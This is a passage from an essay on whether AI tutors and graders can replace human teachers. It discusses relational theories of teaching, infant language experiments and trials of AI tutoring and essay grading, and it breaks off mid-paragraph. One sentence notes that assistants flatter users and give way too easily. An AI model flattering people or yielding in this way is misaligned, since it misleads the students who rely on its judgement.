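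Fisher and Tallant reply that teaching is less closely tied to knowledge than Bakhurst suggests. They imagine a swimming teacher, Sally, who demonstrates the strokes every week and supports Bob in the water. Bob never learns to swim, but Sally was still teaching him. Chemistry teachers are also teaching when they explain the atom as a tiny solar system, though they know this is false. It would be strange to say that a nineteenth-century professor who took a student through Newton's mechanics taught nothing because later physics has shown the theory to be false.

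Fisher and Tallant then discuss two other accounts without choosing between them. In the first, teaching depends on the teacher's intention. They quote a version by the educational philosopher Gary Fenstermacher, in which one person has some content, intends to convey it to another who lacks it, and the two "engage in a relationship" for that purpose. In the second, someone is teaching if and only if a suitable observer in ideal conditions would judge that they are. A suitable observer must be sober, for example.

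Neither account weakens the relational claim much. Fenstermacher's definition includes a relationship, but one so thin that a lecturer can have it with five hundred strangers without being aware of any of them individually. It would be harder for a machine to meet the definition's requirement of intention than its requirement of a relationship. The account based on observers' judgements more easily allows that machines teach, since plenty of sensible people say that an app taught them Spanish. But even if they are right, that settles only how to use the word "teaching", and a student may still miss having someone who is aware of her.

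Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, defend the more demanding idea that teachers vouch for what they teach. They argue that a machine cannot tell anyone anything, because telling is an act for which other people can hold the speaker responsible. A student can blame a lecturer who lies, or who confidently asserts something without checking it, but she cannot sensibly blame a program, because it is not a moral agent. She can still treat the program's output as evidence. If it has only ever reported rain when it was raining, its report is a good reason to expect rain, just as other people's wet umbrellas are, but nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop the same point into a general limit on how machines' outputs can serve as reasons for belief. Greater accuracy would not remove this limit, because it concerns responsibility.

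Sparrow and Flenady also make the bolder claim that AI output is meaningless. They use an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a small child announces that the house is on fire, shows no fear and begins to play with a teddy bear. The child doesn't know what she is saying, because understanding "fire" involves being disposed to act in certain ways, such as running away. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot act because they are not moral agents, and that their sentences therefore have no content.

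The weak step is the inference that something that isn't a moral agent can't act. A dog is not a moral agent, but it can run out of a burning house. Mallory, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, takes the milder view that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a kind of make-believe. People can gain knowledge by joining in the make-believe, so a student could learn about the French Revolution from a chatbot even if, strictly speaking, nobody has told her anything.

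The point about responsibility still holds, but mainly where students have to take a teacher's word for something. The seminar tutor told his students almost nothing, and a student who follows a proof can check each step herself. A university could also vouch for a tutoring program, as the publisher of mathematical tables vouches for numbers that no author chose one by one. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that a program's designers cannot stand behind its words as an author stands behind a book, because the designers may never see those words. The university can vouch that the program is generally reliable, but not that anyone considered this student's question and stands by the answer.

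### Teachers as examples

Sparrow and Flenady argue that even an AI that produced perfect teaching material could not be an example to students. A good teacher shows them what it is like to care about a discipline and accept its standards, and they may begin to imagine becoming historians or engineers themselves. An AI's difficulties also differ from a student's. If a tutor mentions that Hegel made no sense to him until the third reading, a struggling student learns that rereading might help her too, but she cannot copy the way a language model comes to write well about Hegel.

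But students can learn from an example without mutual awareness. A physics student may take Richard Feynman as a model after watching lectures he gave before she was born. Sparrow and Flenady allow something similar for books, in which an author's character can come through. So their argument supports giving students admirable people to learn from, but it does not show that every lesson needs a person who attends to the student. It is also largely an argument about results, since the example is valuable because it helps students come to care.

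Sparrow and Flenady have another argument that fits the relational claim better. They think students discover their own standing through Hegelian recognition, when other people treat them as having authority over what they know. This is partly subjective, since students become more confident, and partly objective, since someone actually acknowledges them as a source of claims, to whom others owe reasons.

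Software might do as well as a teacher on the subjective part. A student might spend three years with an encouraging program and leave university ready to argue with anyone. But if the program is not aware of her, nobody has yet acknowledged her as someone worth arguing with, however confident she feels. That is a loss regardless of how she turns out. The acknowledgement could, however, come from many people besides her calculus teacher, including classmates and the examiner who reads her dissertation.

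### Can software disagree?

Other defenders of human teaching start from dialogue. In *I and Thou* (1923), Martin Buber distinguished the I-It mode, in which I treat what is in front of me as an object to use or describe, from the I-Thou mode, in which I meet another as a whole and do not reduce them to a set of properties. Emmanuel Levinas later argued that another person's face makes an ethical demand on us, and that our categories never fully capture that person. A teacher who decides that a quiet boy is lazy and looks no further has failed him in Levinas' sense.

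Applied to AI, the argument is that education changes people through dialogue with someone unpredictable, not fully knowable and able to disagree. AI systems supposedly agree with their users to keep them as customers, and cannot honestly disagree anyway because they have no point of view. They also cannot share the vulnerability of people exposing their beliefs to one another.

The AI assistants of 2026 contradict their users, find gaps in their arguments and can defend an unpopular position through a long conversation, so the claim that AI cannot disagree is wrong if it is about what these systems do. *ChatGPT, Martin Buber's I-It And Ours* (Liberties, 2026) describes the essayist objecting to Leo Strauss' readings of Maimonides and Spinoza, alone at home with a phone, in what felt like a serious philosophical conversation. Assistants still flatter people and sometimes give way too easily,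 as plenty of human friends do, but developers can reduce those faults in assistants.

Sparrow and Flenady make a related claim that is also out of date. They write that generative AI, except for the rare system with sensors, has access only to what people have said about the world, and that it learns from people's reactions which claims to repeat. Many assistants now take in live images, search for sources and run calculations, and developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

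Matusov, Smith and Shugurova (2024), in *Does ChatGPT4 have a dialogical self*, ask whether a chatbot has its own point of view. They treated ChatGPT4 as a discussion partner and even as a co-author, and found that it wrote from impersonal positions and did not develop personal ones. That finding may not hold for how current models write, since a newer model will readily write "I think Strauss is wrong". Whether anyone holds that opinion depends on whether the model is aware, which is unsettled.

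It may not matter for learning whether a program believes the objections it raises. Teachers often play devil's advocate, and a student can sharpen her reading of Spinoza against an objection that her teacher does not believe. But the program has nothing to lose when it disagrees with her. A classmate who tells her that she has misread Spinoza risks being wrong in front of everyone, and the two will have to get along next week. The MIT Press Reader's *AI Can Teach Our Students the Art of Dialogue* treats the lack of social stakes as useful for practice, because students can challenge an AI more fearlessly. For the same reason, it says that teachers should not present such conversations as a replacement for human ones, which also build bonds between people.

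The claim that AI cannot adapt to students needs similar care. *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* argues that teaching is not a set of separable procedures, because what a teacher learns from marking shapes the next explanation, and the right comment depends on a student's confidence and mood. It also cites evidence that automated evaluators undervalue student work that makes reasonable inferences beyond the text, and sometimes reward answers that are well organised but shallow. These faults are good reasons to be cautious about the systems that have them.

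The argument is less convincing as a permanent barrier. One program can keep a record of a student's essays, questions and mistakes over a whole year and use it in every task, so the tasks do not have to be separate. Another of the article's reasons is that nobody can fully predict human learning, since students misjudge their own understanding and put effort into the wrong things. But human teachers face the same uncertainty, and if they can teach well without fully understanding their students' minds, a machine might not need to either. That leaves the article's appeal to "relational accountability", meaning that someone should answer to the student for how the teaching goes, which a more adaptable program would not provide.

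### If the learner has to do the seeing

Augustine of Hippo gave a reason to doubt that the teacher's nature matters at all. In *De Magistro* ("The Teacher"), a dialogue with his teenage son Adeodatus, he argues that nobody learns from another person's words. Blaschko, in *De Magistro Automaticus*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. We can know something because someone told us, without understanding it. Blaschko knows that atoms are the building blocks of matter, but cannot explain what that means.
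2. Understanding requires an inner act of seeing, the moment when a person finally gets it.
3. Other people can prompt that act or direct our attention, but they cannot perform it for us.
4. Learning ultimately aims at understanding, so no one can produce it in us from outside.

Blaschko first uses this argument against chatbots, then points out that it works just as well against human teachers. For example, a student is stuck on the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees until someone suggests drawing a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. She draws it, notices that the three angles sit side by side along a straight line, and understands. The suggestion could have come from a teacher, a textbook or a program, and she would still have seen for herself why the proof works.

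In Blaschko's reading, Augustine still leaves room for a teacher, who acts as a guide and model and "beholds-with" the student instead of just transmitting information. Blaschko thinks this takes love of truth, humility and care for the student's soul, and that AI cannot embody these. He also suggests that ChatGPT may already be a better Socratic tutor than most professors if the aim is only to transmit the knowledge that academic disciplines value.

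Beholding-with is close to joint attention. When the student says "Oh, I see!", a teacher who also sees why the angles fit can share the moment with her. If the suggestion came from a program that is not aware of anything, she understands the proof equally well, but alone. Blaschko needs the teacher's company to do more than help her understand, because a program might also do that. The most direct reply is that seeing something together is valuable for its own sake, as it was for the neighbours looking at the moon. That is plausible, although a student revising for tomorrow's exam may reasonably not care about this.

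Buber wrote that a person could enter an I-Thou relation with a tree. Some theorists of dialogue conclude from this that dialogue depends on how one approaches the other and does not need two separate minds. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned people's statements back into questions, yet people who knew how it worked talked to it for hours. Wegerif's *Dialogic Intelligence* also rejects the argument that AI cannot take part in dialogue because it lacks real empathy, citing research on learners.

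A person can learn in this way, much as people discover what they think by writing a diary. The relational argument is compatible with this. Its claim is that the machine does not relate to the student, and that the student's open attitude cannot change that. Buber's support is also awkward here, because he insisted that relation is mutual, even with the tree, yet admitted that he had no experience of the tree being conscious.

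Narodowski, an education researcher, argues that automating teaching faces real obstacles, including emotional labour, institutional inertia and schools' role in looking after children, but that none of them rules it out in principle. That may be right, but a class could still lose something if its teaching were automated, just as people who sing together would if their town replaced their choir with excellent loudspeakers.

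### Company in the classroom

*AI Can't Replace Teachers Entirely* (Blog of the APA, 2024), written by a philosophy teacher, supposes that personalised AI instruction beats ordinary classroom teaching on every pen-and-paper test, and sets aside the social skills that students might fail to pick up. It argues that students taught only by AI would still miss out on inquiring together, which it considers valuable in itself as well as for its effects. This nearly applies the identical-verdict test to teaching, and even gives the machine an advantage.

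But students can inquire together without a human teacher. Thirty of them could share a room with an excellent program that poses a question about the Upanishad, gives them time to argue in small groups, and then responds to what they say. Researchers on classroom dialogue have used much simpler software in this way, and one advantage is that children can keep a computer waiting without feeling rude. The students would attend to the text jointly, disagree and recognise one another. The argument is a strong objection to leaving each student alone with a screen, but a much weaker one to using the program in this room.

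Those thirty students still lack Nohl's asymmetry. Classmates can take each other seriously, but none of them is responsible for how the others turn out. A good teacher knows more than they do and wants them to catch up. This asymmetry is a non-instrumental reason to give students at least some human teachers, even if software takes over most of the explaining. Trials of AI tutors cannot refute that reason by measuring what students learn.

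The reason has less force where the alternative to software is no teacher. Sparrow and Flenady expect AI to spread an education much worse than the one universities aim to provide, but they call it an open and difficult ethical question whether to offer it to people who would otherwise get nothing. They mention that correspondence courses could also reach these people. A student who posts her essays to a tutor she never meets does not read with him as the seminar students read with theirs, but he can still answer her as "you" and be responsible for helping her. A program may well answer her faster, and if no tutor is available, it does not deprive her of one.

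## Infants, screens and AI tutors: experiments on learning without a human teacher

Many people who value human teachers also expect students to learn more from them. Experiments can test this expectation, and a well-known one with babies seems to support it.

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of every language. Between six and twelve months, they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American babies from English-speaking homes. They randomly assigned 32 babies, about nine months old, to 12 live sessions in either Mandarin or English over four weeks. In each session, a native speaker read from children's books for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen, often making eye contact and using the babies' names.

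The researchers then tested whether the babies could tell apart two Mandarin syllables, *qi* and *xi*, which English speakers find difficult. One syllable played repeatedly, and the babies learned that turning their heads when it changed would make a toy move. The score averaged how often a baby turned when the syllable changed and how often she correctly didn't turn when it stayed the same, so guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language since birth.

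In a second experiment, 32 more babies had the same number of Mandarin sessions, but with recordings of the same four speakers. Half watched DVDs filmed so that the speaker seemed to look at them, and half heard only the sound. They heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, but neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English.

In a University of Washington press release, Kuhl said that babies can learn in this way "only if the language is produced by a human". But humans also produced the language on the DVDs. Unlike the recorded speakers, the live ones were in the room, could respond to the baby and were aware of her. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show which helped. The babies also paid less attention to the recordings. Observers rated their attention at 3.5 out of 5 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.8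 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Attention may not explain everything, though, since the video group paid more attention than the sound group but learned no more.

The live Mandarin result also rests on only ten babies. Six of the original sixteen did not finish, compared with one of sixteen in the DVD group. If the more restless babies dropped out of the live sessions, those who remained may have been better learners. The recordings were a separate experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign babies to a live speaker or a recording.

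Babies do not always need social interaction to recover a perceptual ability. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes one study in which babies became sensitive again to differences between faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another, one-year-olds became sensitive again to foreign musical rhythms after their parents played a CD at home.

### Being in the room and being responsive

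Here, a teacher counts as responsive if what she does depends on what the child has just done and follows it promptly. Psychologists call this social contingency. It usually comes with mutual awareness, because people respond to a child when they notice her. But a machine could respond without being aware of anyone.

Video chat lets researchers test a teacher who responds to the child but isn't in the room. In a 2014 study, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months made-up verbs, such as "blicking". Twelve had a teacher in person, twelve over video chat and twelve on a recording, according to I-LABS's *New research highlights importance of live interaction for children*. The recording showed the same experimenter teaching a different child, according to Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*. It therefore had the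 smiles and pauses of a real conversation, but they were timed for the other child.

The review *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the test, in which toddlers saw two clips side by side, one showing the action they had been taught, while a voice asked, for example, "Where is meeping?" Judging by where they looked, the toddlers had not learned from the recording, but they had learned from the live person and from video chat, so the teacher did not have to be in the room.

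Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) got a different result in *Let's Chat*. With 176 toddlers aged about 24 or 30 months, they separately varied whether the speaker was in the room or on a screen and whether she responded to the child. The responsive speaker used the child's name and waited when the child got distracted, while the unresponsive one smiled and talked according to a fixed script. She looked into an opaque bucket and said, "Here's a modi!", while a different object was visible in a transparent bin. To learn the word, the child had to work out that it referred to the hidden object.

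Later, another researcher asked each child four times to pick the modi from two objects, so a child who guessed would average two correct answers. With a responsive speaker in the room, the younger children averaged 2.64 and the older ones 3.09. The older children also learned from the scripted speaker in the room, averaging 2.95. Neither age group reliably learned from video, even when the speaker on the screen could see them and respond.

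The task was harder than Roseberry's because the toddlers heard the new word only a few times and had to apply what they had seen on a screen to real objects. They also had no practice talking to the person on the screen beforehand, and Troseth and colleagues collected their data before video chat was common. In an earlier study that they describe, two-year-olds did follow directions from a person on live video after talking and playing games with her for five minutes.

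That contrast gives some support to the idea that openness matters. A toddler who knows only television has no reason to think the woman on the screen can see her. The woman is aware of the child, but this is not open to the child until they have played together. Troseth and colleagues similarly suggest that children learn from television not to expect people on screens to talk about the children's surroundings.

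But a machine can give a baby the same kind of cues as a human teacher. In *Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner*, Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues (2020) showed 36 Japanese one-year-olds an animated character that taught them words for objects. An eye tracker followed where the babies looked. In one version, the character responded to their gaze and indicated which object it was naming. In the other, it did neither. The babies looked more at the correct object after the first version.

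| Teacher | In the room? | Responsive? | Aware of the child? | Did the children learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandarin speaker on DVD | No | No | No | No |
| Person on video chat, teaching verbs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording of a chat with another child | No | No | No | No |
| Live speaker following a script, naming the modi | Yes | No | Yes | At 30 months, but not at 24 |
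| Responsive speaker on live video, naming the modi | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsive animated character | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Nobody was aware of the babies who watched the animated character, yet its responses helped them learn. A baby may have taken the character to be aware of her, as people sometimes do with machines. If so, her impression helped her learn, and a machine can produce that impression without relating to her in return. Tsuji and colleagues changed two cues together, so they cannot tell how much responsiveness contributed by itself. But the study does show that babies' difficulty with recordings does not have to come from a need for mutual awareness.

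Toddlers can learn words from speech addressed to someone else. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers watched a speaker name an object, either to them or to another adult. They were more likely to learn the word when the speaker addressed the other adult, both in person and on video. This counts against the view that a child learns words only when someone relates to her as "you", although the toddlers were still watching two people relate to each other.

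The finding that recordings teach nothing may depend on the test. In *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, Bannard and Tomasello (2012) taught words to two-year-olds with and without interaction. When an experimenter asked them to point to the right object, the children succeeded only with words they had learned through interaction, but they looked at the right object for both sets of words. Social teaching may help children use a word with other people as well as connect it with an object.

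A larger experiment modelled on Kuhl's did not find that live teaching was better. In *Can Infants Perceive and Learn New Information from Extended Reality?* (Liu, Condie and colleagues, 2026), 144 Australian babies watched a puppet show that was performed live, projected at life size from the next room, or recorded and projected. The two puppets' names differed only in Mandarin tone, which was rising for one and dipping for the other. Babies under a year old showed no sign of having learned the names in any condition, so their results cannot show whether live teaching is better at the age Kuhl studied.

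Babies of 18 to 24 months who heard the dipping name looked at the correct puppet 57% to 63% of the time, with no reliable difference between live and projected shows. Liu and colleagues count this as learning. But when the babies heard the rising name, they still looked at the puppet with the dipping name 55% to 58% of the time. They may have preferred that puppet without knowing which name belonged to which puppet, so the experiment is weak evidence that recordings can replace people.

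### Extra English lessons in Nigeria

A fifteen-year-old can learn from a book and may need much less from a teacher than a baby does. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers randomly chose which interested students could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in 2024. The students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

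At the end, all the students took a test on paper, without the chatbot. Those offered the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move a typical student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. The total score included questions about AI and digital skills, which the programme was likely to help with. The gain was 0.24 standard deviations on English alone and 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year.

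The comparison group attended only their usual classes, so the trial compares up to 18 extra hours of English with a chatbot against no extra hours. It cannot show that the chatbot was better than a teacher, or even a good textbook, would have been in the same time.

The students worked in pairs at shared computers, while a teacher gave them an opening prompt, walked round the room and kept them on task. At the end they discussed what they had learned. Two students reading a chatbot's answer on one screen can attend to it jointly, and the teacher can notice when they are stuck. The trial shows that software can be useful to students who are working with a partner and a teacher, but not that they can do without those relationships.

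About 64% of the students offered the programme took the final test, compared with 50% of the others. The result could be misleading if the missing students differed between the groups, but De Simone and colleagues still found a gain when they used a method that allows for this. When they left out the largest school, the gain fell to 0.16 and became statistically uncertain. Some students in the comparison group also got into the sessions, which would make the measured gain too small.

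The researchers equate the gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this comparison relies on an estimate that students in low- and middle-income countries improve their literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The figure is therefore large partly because students there learn little in an ordinary school year.

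An earlier trial in Ghana tested a mathematics tutor that worked through WhatsApp, again without comparing it to a human tutor. Students who used it improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, while those without it improved by 2.12 points, according to the same review. De Simone and colleagues give the effect as 0.36 standard deviations.

### AI and human tutors compared

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared AI and human tutors more directly, with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics website where students can chat with a tutor in writing. Students who had help from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. But human tutors supervised the AI, so the study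 compared human tutors with supervised AI, not with AI alone.

The human tutors in that trial also used only written chat, so any benefit from seeing and hearing a teacher was less likely to show. For *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,383 adults, from a pool of students mostly aged 18 to 23, for a paid study of tutoring for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school. In this study, human tutors taught one student at a time by live video call, while AI tutors used typed chat without human supervision. A comparison group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.

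Every participant took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour in one of these conditions, and took a second test alone. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the comparison group, which is between one and two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 percentage points less than students with a human tutor.

Northcutt and colleagues decided what difference between AI and human tutors would be small enough to ignore, then tested whether the true difference was likely to be within that limit. They did this because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so failing to find a clear one would not have shown that the tutors were equally good. They set the limit at 4.09 percentage points in either direction, or about one question in 27. Their 90% confidence interval ran from 2.18 points in favour of human tutors to 1.03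 in favour of AI, well within the limit. AI tutoring was therefore equivalent to human tutoring overall, and also in mathematics alone. The verbal results alone did not establish equivalence, and average verbal scores were slightly higher with human tutors.

This is hard to reconcile with Corbin, Tai and Flenady's prediction that feedback becomes noise when recognition fails. If software cannot recognise anyone, thousands of its comments should have been noise to these students, and they were not. The prediction may still be right about comments on an essay, where a student has more personally at stake than in a multiple-choice question.

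Northcutt and colleagues did not include a group who practised GRE questions by themselves for an hour. Perhaps most of the benefit came from practice, and both kinds of tutor helped mainly by keeping students working. An hour with a stranger is also a poor test of a relationship that usually takes months to develop. A brief meeting with someone who was aware of the student added little or nothing to her score, but the study did not test what a teacher who had known her for a year might add.

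Response speed may also have mattered with the AI tutors, which took from about 2 to 31 seconds to reply. In mathematics, students with faster tutors sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and students who got more right improved more. These are only associations, and they did not appear in the verbal sessions. But Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies help explain why some models taught as well as humans did even though experts rated their lesson planning poorly. Prompt replies may help adults as they help toddlers, whether they come from a person or a machine.

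Testing students without the AI is essential, because help during practice can hide a lack of learning. Northcutt and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in Türkiye by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted AI help did better during practice but worse when working alone. De Simone and colleagues note that results were better when the researchers instructed the AI to protect learning rather than let students depend on it. Both versions were machines, so the difference came from how the software helped.

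The GRE students took their second test right after the hour of tutoring, and the Nigerian students took theirs at the end of the six weeks, so neither result shows how much they would remember a year later. Longer trials could show an advantage for human teachers, perhaps because students work harder over time for someone who knows them.

### What a test score can settle

Such a finding would give schools a good reason to employ human teachers, but an instrumental one. Likewise, the success of AI tutors counts against the claim that students need a relationship to learn, but the relationship could still be worth having anyway.

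Better trials could not remove this limit. A teacher's awareness of a student can affect her learning only through what the teacher does and what the student believes about the teacher. If a program matched a human in both respects, the student would learn the same amount, whether or not anyone was aware of her. The identical-verdict test is about this kind of case, so measuring how much students learn cannot answer it.

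The cheapest AI tutor in the GRE study used about seven cents' worth of computing per session, and Northcutt and colleagues put the price of a human tutor at $75 an hour. If the two teach equally well, anyone who wants human tutors for the sake of the relationship has to explain why that relationship is worth the extra money, especially to a student who cannot pay it.

People value some kinds of teaching for more than what the student learns. If a trial found that four-year-olds learned as many new words from a recording as from their father reading the same bedtime story, few fathers would conclude that they might as well play the recording. But a student who books an hour of GRE practice may want only a higher score. A seminar on the Upanishads could be closer to either case, and its students' marks would not show which.

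## An essay marked by software: assessment as recognition of its author

In April 2013 edX, an online education venture run by Harvard and MIT, announced software that could grade students' essays. *New test for computers*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Star Tribune, says that human graders first had to mark 100 essays. The software then identified which measurable features of the text, such as particular terms or phrases, were associated with high marks. According to The New Atlantis, it used those features to predict the mark a human would give each further essay.

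Anant Agarwal, edX's president, argued that students could improve an essay straight away instead of waiting for a teacher, and that the software's grades varied about as much as grades vary between teachers. Critics doubted that the software could follow a line of thought. One of them, Les Perelman, was well known for writing nonsense essays that got high marks from grading programs.

A nonsense essay would be much less likely to fool a current language model, which can summarise an argument and point out where it contradicts itself. A teacher also doesn't need 100 marked essays to get started. She can paste in an essay and a rubric (a list of marking criteria) and get a grade and a page of comments. *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey in which about a third of teachers used AI tools. Of these, 13% used them to grade low-stakes assignments and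 3% to grade high-stakes ones. *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students’ Work* (Allgood and Aniefuna, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of teachers who use AI think it has improved their grading and feedback.

Much depends on whether the marking is *formative*, meant to help a student improve, or *summative*, meant to certify what she has achieved. UC Davis' *AI Is Problematic. Why Does PAIRR Use It?* describes a formative use in the university's writing courses, where a student gets comments on her draft from classmates and then from an AI tool. In March 2026 a committee at the University of Missouri (2026) proposed barring educators from using AI tools to determine grades, a summative use.

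### Writing to somebody

In its statement on assessment, the Modern Language Association (MLA, 2026), an American organization for scholars of language and literature, accepts that generative AI might have some use, but holds that it should never replace human feedback or be the sole means of grading an essay. Several of its reasons are instrumental. For example, AI systems can be biased, and teachers get to know how their students think by commenting on their writing. But the MLA also appeals to "communication as a human act". In *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026), its task force adds that education is relational, and warns of a "dead classroom" in which students' bots write for their professors' bots.

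The MLA does not spell out how the appeal to communication counts against software. One way to do so is this:

1. A student who writes an essay addresses it to a reader, whom she is trying to get to see something.
2. The fitting response is a reply, which answers what she said.
3. Only someone who has read the essay can reply to it.
4. Software processes the text but does not read it in the relevant sense, because it is not aware of anyone trying to say something.
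5. So a mark from software is not a reply, even if a good reader would have given the same mark.

Suppose you email a friend to ask when her party starts, and her automatic out-of-office message happens to include the time. You have found out what you wanted to know, but she has not replied to you. On this argument, accurate comments from software are like that message.

School essays are unusual messages, though. A student writes about the causes of the First World War because her teacher told her to, and the teacher already knows them. Tamara Tate, who studies digital learning, asks in Schwartz's article why students are writing if they have no human audience. They might also write to find out what they think, to practise arguing, or to pass the course. In Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026), a teacher tells students, paraphrasing a science-fiction writer, that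 their teacher cares about them and not about their essay. But that care doesn't make the essay a message to the teacher, just as a swimming coach's care for the swimmers doesn't make their front crawl a message to the coach.

Unlike front crawl, an essay makes claims and gives reasons for them. Even a reluctant student who writes "therefore" is trying to show that something follows. But she may be offering her reasons to readers in general, and then a classmate could reply to them while software grades the essay. So we can conclude that somebody should read the essay, but not that the same person must grade it.

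The idea of a reply also suits formative comments better than summative grades. In The New Atlantis, the philosopher Joshua Schulz treats a grade as part of a conversation with the student, and recommends giving a clever but lazy student less than the work deserves and a struggling but passionate one more. These grades might do both students good. But a grade usually has other readers, such as a medical school that wants to know how well its applicants write, and these grades would mislead them. They would also be unfair to a student who got the mark they earned and is competing with these two for a place. A grade that serves as a certificate has to be accurate first of all, and examiners who mark anonymous scripts cannot adjust it to the student.

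### Tears over a politics essay

In the Hippo Reads essay, the Australian philosopher Glenn McLaren argues from Hegel that people develop through a struggle for recognition. When McLaren was in his first year at university, a politics lecturer he respected posted one of his essays back to him with over half a page of typed comments. The lecturer began by calling it one of the best essays on the topic that he or she had read. McLaren was in tears because he realised he might one day belong among people like the lecturer.

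McLaren contrasts this with the experience of a friend's daughter. Machines had marked most of her first-year work, including an eighty-question multiple-choice exam. She was fairly sure that none of her own teachers had marked any of it, and she felt alienated and cheated. He concludes that because machines do not give us recognition, "their assessments of us are meaningless".

His story fits Hegel's point that recognition is worth having only from someone whose standing one accepts. But "meaningless" is too strong. A thermometer doesn't recognise a patient, yet a reading of 39 degrees means she has a fever. Likewise, a student can learn how good her essay is from an accurate software grade of 62, and that is most of what a summative grade is for.

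Some of the daughter's complaints were also about people. She suspected that the university had paid outside markers to grade the rest of her work by strict formulas, and her teachers kept changing. McLaren's own story is about a triumph, but for a student whose essay earns 20, recognition has to come from formative comments that explain what went wrong. A human marker who writes only "20" at the bottom doesn't provide that recognition.

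Schulz's argument fits the identical-verdict test better. A teacher does not give a plagiarised paper the same grade as an original one, even if the words are identical, because the plagiarised paper is not a sign of the student's thinking. By the same reasoning, comments with nobody's thinking behind them might be worth less than a teacher's, even if they match word for word.

The two cases are only partly alike. A copied essay doesn't show a teacher what the student can do, which is largely why teachers set essays. But students read comments mainly to learn how to write better, and they can learn that from software's comments. A student can't learn from those comments what somebody thought of her essay, because nobody has formed a view of it.

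### Chicago-style hot dogs

Heather Van Otterloo, a middle school English teacher in Missouri, uses AI to draft comments on her students' writing and checks them before passing them on. She told Schwartz that a student writing a paragraph about whether ketchup belongs on hot dogs might use the phrase "Chicago-style" without explanation. The software treats the phrase as a non sequitur, but Van Otterloo knows it is there because people in Chicago traditionally eat their hot dogs without ketchup.

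This is a point about accuracy, and it does not prove that only a person can understand what a child is trying to say. Plenty of websites explain Chicago-style hot dogs, and a better model could make the connection. Where the missing knowledge is about a particular student, software could keep a record of her earlier work. Van Otterloo also thinks the paragraph needs work, and says that she then has to teach the student to make the connection explicit. But a student who is told that Chicago is irrelevant will probably cut it, while one who is told that she has skipped a step can add the step.

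Other complaints about AI marking are also about accuracy. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a testing organisation, gave ChatGPT more than 13,000 student essays that experts had already scored from 1 to 6. On average, its scores were lower than the experts' by 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students, and by 1.1 points for Asian American students. That extra 0.2 would be a serious injustice in a summative grade, which can affect a student for years. The Edutopia writer reports that school districts found a significant discrepancy when they had humans re-mark answers that AI had scored in a state English exam. These are strong reasons not to trust these systems with grades, but developers can measure and reduce such errors.

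Suppose, then, that the software does understand the reference and writes exactly what Van Otterloo would have written: "Explain what Chicago has to do with it." The student makes the same correction either way. But she relied on something that she and her reader both knew, as people do when they make a joke, and Van Otterloo understood her. If software is not aware of anything, it gives her the right advice without anyone having understood her.

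That may be a small loss in a paragraph about ketchup, but it would matter more in an essay about the death of the student's grandfather, or in one that took her a month. Chad Hemmelgarn, a high school teacher in Ohio, told Schwartz that students make themselves vulnerable when they hand in a big writing project, and that not reading it would betray their trust.

To avoid this loss, a teacher has to read the essay, but she may not have to write the comments. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, included a student who accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected comments the teacher had pasted in without reading. This is only one student's opinion, but the distinction is a good one. Jen Roberts, a teacher in San Diego, sometimes reads and scores a short piece of writing before she asks an AI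 tool for comments. She pastes in the tool's praise if she gave the work full marks, and its criticism if she didn't. She has responded to the student's work in words she did not write, as people do when they choose a printed birthday card. Even the Edutopia writer, who has promised never to use AI to evaluate students' work, uses a bank of stock comments.

### The same words with a different label

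If it matters to people that somebody has read what they wrote, they should respond differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them. Psychologists have mostly tested this with emotional support. For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives, then gave each person a reply from either another participant or the chatbot Bing Chat. They told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from AI, regardless of who had actually written it.

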